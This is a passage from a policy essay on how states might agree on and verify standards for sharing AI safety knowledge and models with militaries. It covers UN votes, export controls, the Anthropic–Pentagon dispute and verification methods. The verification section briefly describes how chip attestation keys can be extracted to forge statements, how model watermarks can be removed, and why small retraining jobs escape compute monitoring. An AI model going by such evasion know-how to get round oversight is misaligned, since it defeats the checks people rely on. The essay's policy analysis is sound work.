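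The ministry's engineers could use the same map to fix the fault, and Kitware is exploring how to combine the maps with its degraded pictures to explain failures. So the tool can improve targeting as well as oversight. An enemy with a copy of the detector could also use the tool to see which features the detector relies on, then cover them with a net.

None of this matters much for a free tool, because the ministry could download it even if the provider refused. The provider should take more care with an unpublished tool that can edit a general-purpose model's activations, and should run it on its own machines.

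Reviewers would probably disagree most about the benefit. Fujimoto and Benz argue that interpretability methods are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A reviewer who agreed would see little benefit in a ministry's request to use them to prove its detector safe. But the methods could still expose a serious fault, and finding one tractor problem before a war might justify the request. Reviewers would also have to decide whether a more accurate detector counts as a harm or as protection for civilians, which they couldn't determine from a test score.

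### Hosted access for a university with defence ties

Suppose the university in the earthquake zone has a department that develops sensors for its country's army. The engineers who want the damage model work in another building. A rule against defence ties would exclude them, along with a large share of the world's best AI researchers. Gupta and colleagues note that the Pentagon funds much advanced academic research on AI, and that analysts believe some Chinese civilian research programmes also receive military funding.

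Under the standard, the reviewer would instead assess the team, and could approve named accounts for one year, limited to images of the university's own province. The outputs could include probabilities, and the laboratory would check the logs each month. The sensor department would get no accounts. The laboratory could suspend the team if the team's uploads no longer fit the stated purpose.

The reviewer still has to assume that the team could copy the model. Let *H* be 50, because a damage map is only one part of a targeting system, *m* be 0.2 and *B* be 1. The decision then changes when *p* reaches 0.1. One reviewer might see two departments that share almost nothing and choose 0.05. Another might know that the army can order the university to hand over its files and choose 0.2. Both could defend their figures, but they would reach opposite decisions.

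The reviewer could narrow the gap by asking who appoints the head of the engineering team, whether its staff have worked on army contracts, and whether national law lets the university refuse the army. If doubt remained, the laboratory could run the test itself on pictures the university sent and return only the error rates. The university would then learn how far to trust the model, but it could not use the model after an earthquake.

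### Weights tuned for targeting

The last request is for the weights of a detector trained on real military footage. The weights have no civilian purpose, the recipient could use them immediately, and nobody could take them back. Much of their value comes from scarce military footage, and they carry what the model learned from it. If *m* is 0.8 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, the expected harm is 4, and a reviewer applying the rule should refuse.

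Most reviewers would agree when the recipient is a rival or a stranger, but they would disagree about allies. A government might want a friendly army to have the detector, and Ukraine is deliberately helping its allies build better targeting models. The benefit in such cases is military strength. A standard for sharing safety knowledge should not count that as *B*, because then any arms sale could pass as research access. The reviewer should send such requests to the officials who license weapons.

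A request from safety researchers is harder. They might want to find out whether the detector mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, and what inside the model causes the error. Some reviewers would give a trusted team the weights, because outside experts may find a fault that the army has missed. Others would point out that the team could do nearly all of this work at the provider's site, on a computer with no outside connection. The second view seems stronger for a detector that a visitor can study in a few weeks. But on-site access lets the provider decide who visits and for how long, and an army with something to hide could make the visit too short to be useful.

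## Whether states could agree on such a standard and check it

Governments would have to adopt a common standard before their reviewers could apply it. Those that supply advanced AI would mostly want grounds for refusing requests, while many of those making the requests would want limits on refusals. Each side would also want to verify the other's compliance, which is hard when an army can use a small model without leaving anything for an inspector to find.

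### What different governments want

The Trump administration objects to international rules on military AI in general. When the US delegation voted against the UN's 2025 resolution, it warned of a regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports. This is consistent with the United States' heavy reliance on export controls, because both positions leave decisions about American technology with the US government. American officials can argue that they can change a national rule in weeks while a negotiated one takes years, and that they would struggle to check whether Russia or China complied. Relying on national rules hurts foreign users, who lost access to Anthropic's models without warning in June 2026.

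China presents itself as more willing to accept rules, as long as the UN writes them. At the A Coruña summit, Li Chijiang of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department called for human control over weapons and an end to the pursuit of "absolute military advantage". According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li also favoured "tiered and categorized management", which sounds compatible with a standard that treats model weights more strictly than test methods.

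The best-known explanation of why China didn't sign comes from Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, not the ministry. Jin argues that "responsible use" is vague and that the text does nothing to offset the lead of states that moved early. The first complaint is fair, since the text contains no thresholds. A detailed standard would fix that, but it could make it harder for late starters to catch up. They gain the most from each item they receive, so a marginal-risk test would restrict them most, even if reviewers applied it honestly.

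Many developing states have the same worry, and they want technology and training as well as promises of fair treatment. A standard could meet part of this demand by guaranteeing the safest items, such as test methods and audit procedures, to any state that asks. It could not guarantee model weights in the same way without abandoning its test for separating research access from capability transfer.

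The Netherlands and South Korea lead a group of middle powers, which are influential states that can't set the rules alone. According to RSIS, the two could keep the REAIM summits going without either superpower. Common rules would make American and Chinese decisions more predictable for them. But they also have reasons to want export controls, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need.

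Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" (Dawn carried the report). They might all be safer if they all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. The dilemma fits limits on the use of AI better than it fits the sharing of safety knowledge. A government that explains how to test a detector in fog loses almost nothing if its rival shares nothing in return, and it gains if the rival's guns make fewer mistakes near the border.

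### The dispute over peaceful uses

Since 2021, China has raised the argument about access four times at the UN General Assembly, each time through a resolution on "peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly adopted the first version, resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions.

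The 2024 version refers to "the inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. In the weapons treaties, that exchange is part of a bargain, but the resolution extends the right to every state without adding a new duty. It also expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports and attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", which would include the Australia Group.

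Western governments reply that export controls make peaceful trade easier, because suppliers sell more readily when they trust that buyers won't divert the goods. This argument is plausible for reactors, which suppliers might never sell without safeguards, but less convincing for buyers the controls exclude.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved the 2024 text by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. The roll call in the Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) closely follows membership of export-control groups. At least 37 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members voted against the text. Among the other members, India and Mexico abstained, South Africa voted for it, and Russia co-sponsored it.

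The committee voted separately on the paragraph about export restrictions and kept it by 87 votes to 53. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained from that vote but supported the resolution as a whole. They seem to want better access without condemning export controls, so they might accept a standard that allowed refusals but required published criteria and a way to appeal.

Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports that the committee approved the fourth version at the end of October 2026. The full Assembly followed on 4 December, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned the "abuse" of export controls. China has itself required export licences for several rare-earth metals since April 2025.

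Russia made a similar argument about civilian AI that November, when it sponsored a draft resolution in another committee. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI should not be the monopoly of selected states or companies, according to Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected, and the draft passed with fewer than half of the votes, counting abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

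| Subject | Main sponsors | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful uses | China | Assembly, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| Peaceful uses | China | Committee, November 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| Military AI | Netherlands, South Korea | Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Mexico | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Civilian AI governance | Russia | Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

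Support for the peaceful-uses resolution grew by 24 votes between 2021 and 2024, but opposition stayed at 53. China was winning over states that had abstained or not voted, while most of the states that supply advanced technology remained opposed. States vote by huge majorities to discuss military AI, but they divide over texts about who is entitled to the technology, a question that a standard on sharing would have to settle.

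The peaceful-uses text would not settle the university's request. In it, states urge one another not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", but no treaty obliges anyone to share a damage model, so a refusal would probably comply with the text. The text also makes an exception for non-proliferation obligations, but these concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the exception does not cover a model that finds howitzers. The text also has no test for whether a model useful to both rescuers and gunners is for peaceful purposes.

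### Why exporters have acted outside Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the obvious place for exporters to agree on controls for AI. But its members decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block a new entry on the control lists, even one meant to keep technology from the Russian army. The other members can't easily expel Russia, because the founding document has no procedure for doing so and creating one would need Russia's consent.

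Since the invasion of Ukraine, like-minded members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have increasingly written the same controls into their national laws without waiting for the whole group to agree. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and others did this in 2024 for quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. The US Commerce Department adopted matching controls that September and let exporters send many of the items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to copy the list. In 2025, the European Union expanded its common control list to include items that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt.

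Governments could use the same method for AI knowledge. Each member of a group would adopt the same criteria for reviewing requests and accept the others' decisions, so a university that had passed a review in Canada would not need another in Japan. However, national lists can diverge when no common body maintains them. States outside the group would also have more reason to complain that a few rich countries decide who gets technology.

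### What an inspector can see

Arms inspectors prefer to measure something physical. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show how much arms control has depended on measurements that experts on both sides can check. An artillery computer gives off no comparable signal to show whether the damage model is on it.

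Inspectors can observe a good deal about AI. Advanced chips appear in sales and customs records, and large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. Military contracts and tenders sometimes name the models an army wants, as Chinese tenders for DeepSeek did. Researchers publish papers about military adaptations. A provider that hosts a model has access logs, although a foreign inspector would have to trust that the provider had not edited them.

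Tenders and papers are useful only while armies keep publishing them. If governments began refusing requests because of published military research, armies would most likely publish less, and inspectors would lose one of their best sources.

Copied files are much harder to detect. Nobody can inspect a conversation in which a visiting engineer explains why a training run failed. A later change of purpose may leave no trace. For example, the chips, contracts and provider's records would not change if a general ordered the university to hand over a laptop containing the damage model.

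### Proposals for verifying computing power

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computing power because chips are easier to find than files. The simplest involve counting chips and checking where they are. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can be no more than 600 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. The method still requires a way to confirm that the reply came from the right chip and not from another machine.

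Other proposals concern what the chips are doing. Some servers can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running, which a distant inspector can check. But in a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers with physical access to a server used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign these statements, which would let them sign false ones. This is a serious weakness because a state under inspection would have physical access to all its own servers.

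Yonadav Shavit described a more ambitious scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory. The developer would keep a record of the data, code and intermediate weights from each training run. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to confirm that every saved fingerprint matched a declared run, repeating short stretches of training if necessary. They would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could assemble a large number of unmonitored chips.

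Random sampling works well against large violations. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and a secret training run uses 1,000 of them for long enough to leave detectable traces. If inspectors check 30 chips, the probability that they miss the run is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the secret run uses a single chip, they have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

The scheme remains a research proposal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three approaches that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.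 The study covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

### Whether inspectors would notice a small tuned model

An army that retrained the damage model would need far less computing power than that. Suppose the model has 300 million weights, divides each picture into 1,000 pieces and goes through 301 pictures a hundred times. At six operations per weight for each piece, the training takes

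6 × (3 × 10^8) × 301 × 1,000 × 100 ≈ 5 × 10^16 operations.

A gaming computer that manages 10^13 useful operations per second would finish this job in about an hour and a half. The threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was almost two billion times the computation the job needs, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing applies only to hundreds of advanced chips. Monitoring every large data centre would not reveal the job.

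The provider could instead mark the model itself. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Yossi Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong answers to a secret set of abstract pictures. Anyone who obtained a suspect model could check for the mark by showing it those pictures. If the provider used 20 pictures and assigned each one of four damage grades at random, an unrelated model that guessed would match all 20 about once in a trillion tries. The provider could also mark each recipient's copy differently, to identify who had leaked it.

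The marks survived further training in the original experiments, but other researchers have since found ways to remove some marks of this kind. The laboratory would also need to obtain the army's model, perhaps from a captured drone, and by then the army would have used it. Recipients already fear hidden triggers in foreign software, so a provider should tell them that the mark exists, even though this would prompt a dishonest recipient to look for it.

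| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Would it detect a retrained damage model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and sales records | Large data centres and chip purchases | Available now | No |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Available for some chips | No |
| Signed statements from servers | What software a monitored machine is running | Available, but open to forgery | Only on a monitored machine |
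| Saved fingerprints of weights | Undeclared large training runs | Research proposal | Almost certainly not |
| Marks hidden in the model | Whether a recovered copy came from the provider | Works in experiments | Yes, if someone recovers a copy and the mark survives |
| Whistleblowers | What staff have seen or been told to do | Available now | Possibly |

Whistleblowing is the only method in the table that doesn't depend on a large computer or a recovered copy. A technician who installs the university's model on an artillery computer knows it is there, however small the file is. A standard could require recipients to tell their staff what they agreed to and whom to contact if someone breaks the agreement. That would help less in countries where a technician would go to prison for reporting the army.

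Verifying computing power could therefore support rules about the largest models, and the research that Baker and colleagues call for is worth doing. But a provider can't use this kind of verification to check whether the recipient of a small model has kept a promise. The provider would have to limit the damage in advance by choosing a form of access on the assumption that some recipients will cheat.

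### When a company's rules and a government's differ

Companies now make most decisions about access to advanced models, through their terms of use and trusted-access programmes. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested whether a company could keep its own limits when its government wanted them removed.

Anthropic had worked with US defence and intelligence agencies since late 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) traces the later dispute to two limits Anthropic set on the use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. It also refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable for them.

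In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep military contractors from using its models in their defence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

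The Pentagon had reason to resist the company's limits. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army can't safely depend on a supplier that might withdraw a model during a war. The company also had reason to insist on them, because the law may permit uses for which a model is too unreliable, and the company knows more than most customers about how the model fails. The dispute also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little when a competitor is ready to sell. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, so the Pentagon may have objected as much to a company enforcing limits as to the limits themselves.

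Wei and Shu advise armies to make AI models replaceable. The army would keep its own software for assigning tasks to models, recording what the models do and requiring human approval, so that it could switch suppliers without rebuilding the system. Wei and Shu are promoting their own design and test nothing, but the advice is sensible for any military buyer. Following it would also weaken a standard that only companies enforced, because an army that could change models in a day would move to the least strict supplier.

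Four months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting military users too much, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop serving foreigners because its safeguards were too weak. The two departments had different concerns, so their decisions don't strictly contradict each other. But a company that must satisfy both has no stable rule to apply, and a foreign customer can't tell which department will prevail.

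A standard would need to divide this authority explicitly. Companies could review ordinary requests, since they hold the models and the logs. Governments could review requests for dangerous weights and hear appeals. A government could overrule a company's approval, as it already can under export law. But it should not be able to punish a company for a refusal that follows the standard, because otherwise an army could pressure the company into dropping its promise to keep a model from certain uses. Few defence ministries are likely to accept that condition for their own purchases, so states might have to limit it to foreign transfers.

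### Three ways to reach an agreement

States could try to negotiate a universal text at the UN. Only this option would give the countries asking for help an equal say, and they would probably accept refusals more readily under criteria they had helped to write. It could also hold Chinese and American suppliers to the same rule, which matters because a refusal by one achieves little if the other approves. In October 2026, 171 states voted for a regular dialogue on military AI, so most governments are at least willing to meet.

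The main argument against such a standard is that negotiators would first have to settle the dispute over peaceful uses. They would probably settle it with a phrase each side could interpret in its own way, which is how the A Coruña text ended up with "where consistent with national security". The autonomous-weapons talks are also discouraging, since after nine years of expert work states have agreed only to start drafting. The General Assembly could adopt a text by majority vote over American objections, but it couldn't make American companies share anything.

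A standard among like-minded states could be much more precise. Members could use the same thresholds, exchange some intelligence about applicants and recognise each other's reviews. They could also start soon, since they have already coordinated their controls on quantum computers in this way. If they published the criteria and accepted requests from anyone, a university could benefit even if its government had not joined.

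However, a like-minded group would leave out China, which produces most of the capable open models. If the members refused to give an army a detector, it could download a Chinese one. The members may also be less like-minded than the term implies. Delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. A group without the United States would be easier to assemble, but it would control far fewer of the models that people want.

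The third option is a short list of items that two rivals, most usefully the United States and China, agree are safe to share. It could include a blank incident form, statistical methods for deciding how many test pictures an army needs, a general list of weather conditions to test in, and a procedure for confirming that a model hasn't changed since its last test. Neither government would have to define a dangerous capability or judge the other's intentions. They would hardly need inspectors, because an army would gain nothing by diverting a blank form.

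A list of safe items would also age better than a list of forbidden ones, which becomes less safe as people invent dangers it doesn't cover. The list of safe items mostly becomes too cautious as more techniques become public, and the two governments can add those later.

American and Chinese leaders have also accepted commitments with each other that they would not accept from the UN. A year after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 118 states voted for a UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems. The United States voted against it, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The resolution covered more than the presidents' one-sentence agreement, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a short bilateral text is easier for the two governments to accept.

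The methods on a bilateral list would be safe to share largely because they are simple or already public, so the benefit could be small. Any benefit would come mainly from both armies using the same methods and from officials getting used to exchanging them before a crisis. Those habits might not survive a change of president, as the endorsers of the US-led declaration found in 2025. The list would also not help anyone else unless the two governments published it.

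The bilateral list looks the most achievable of the three, and the like-minded standard is the most likely to produce consistent decisions on harder requests. The United States and China could begin with the list while a wider group worked on the criteria, since neither project depends on the other. But the university with the earthquake problem would have to wait for the criteria, because neither government is likely to put a working damage model on a list of things safe to give a rival.
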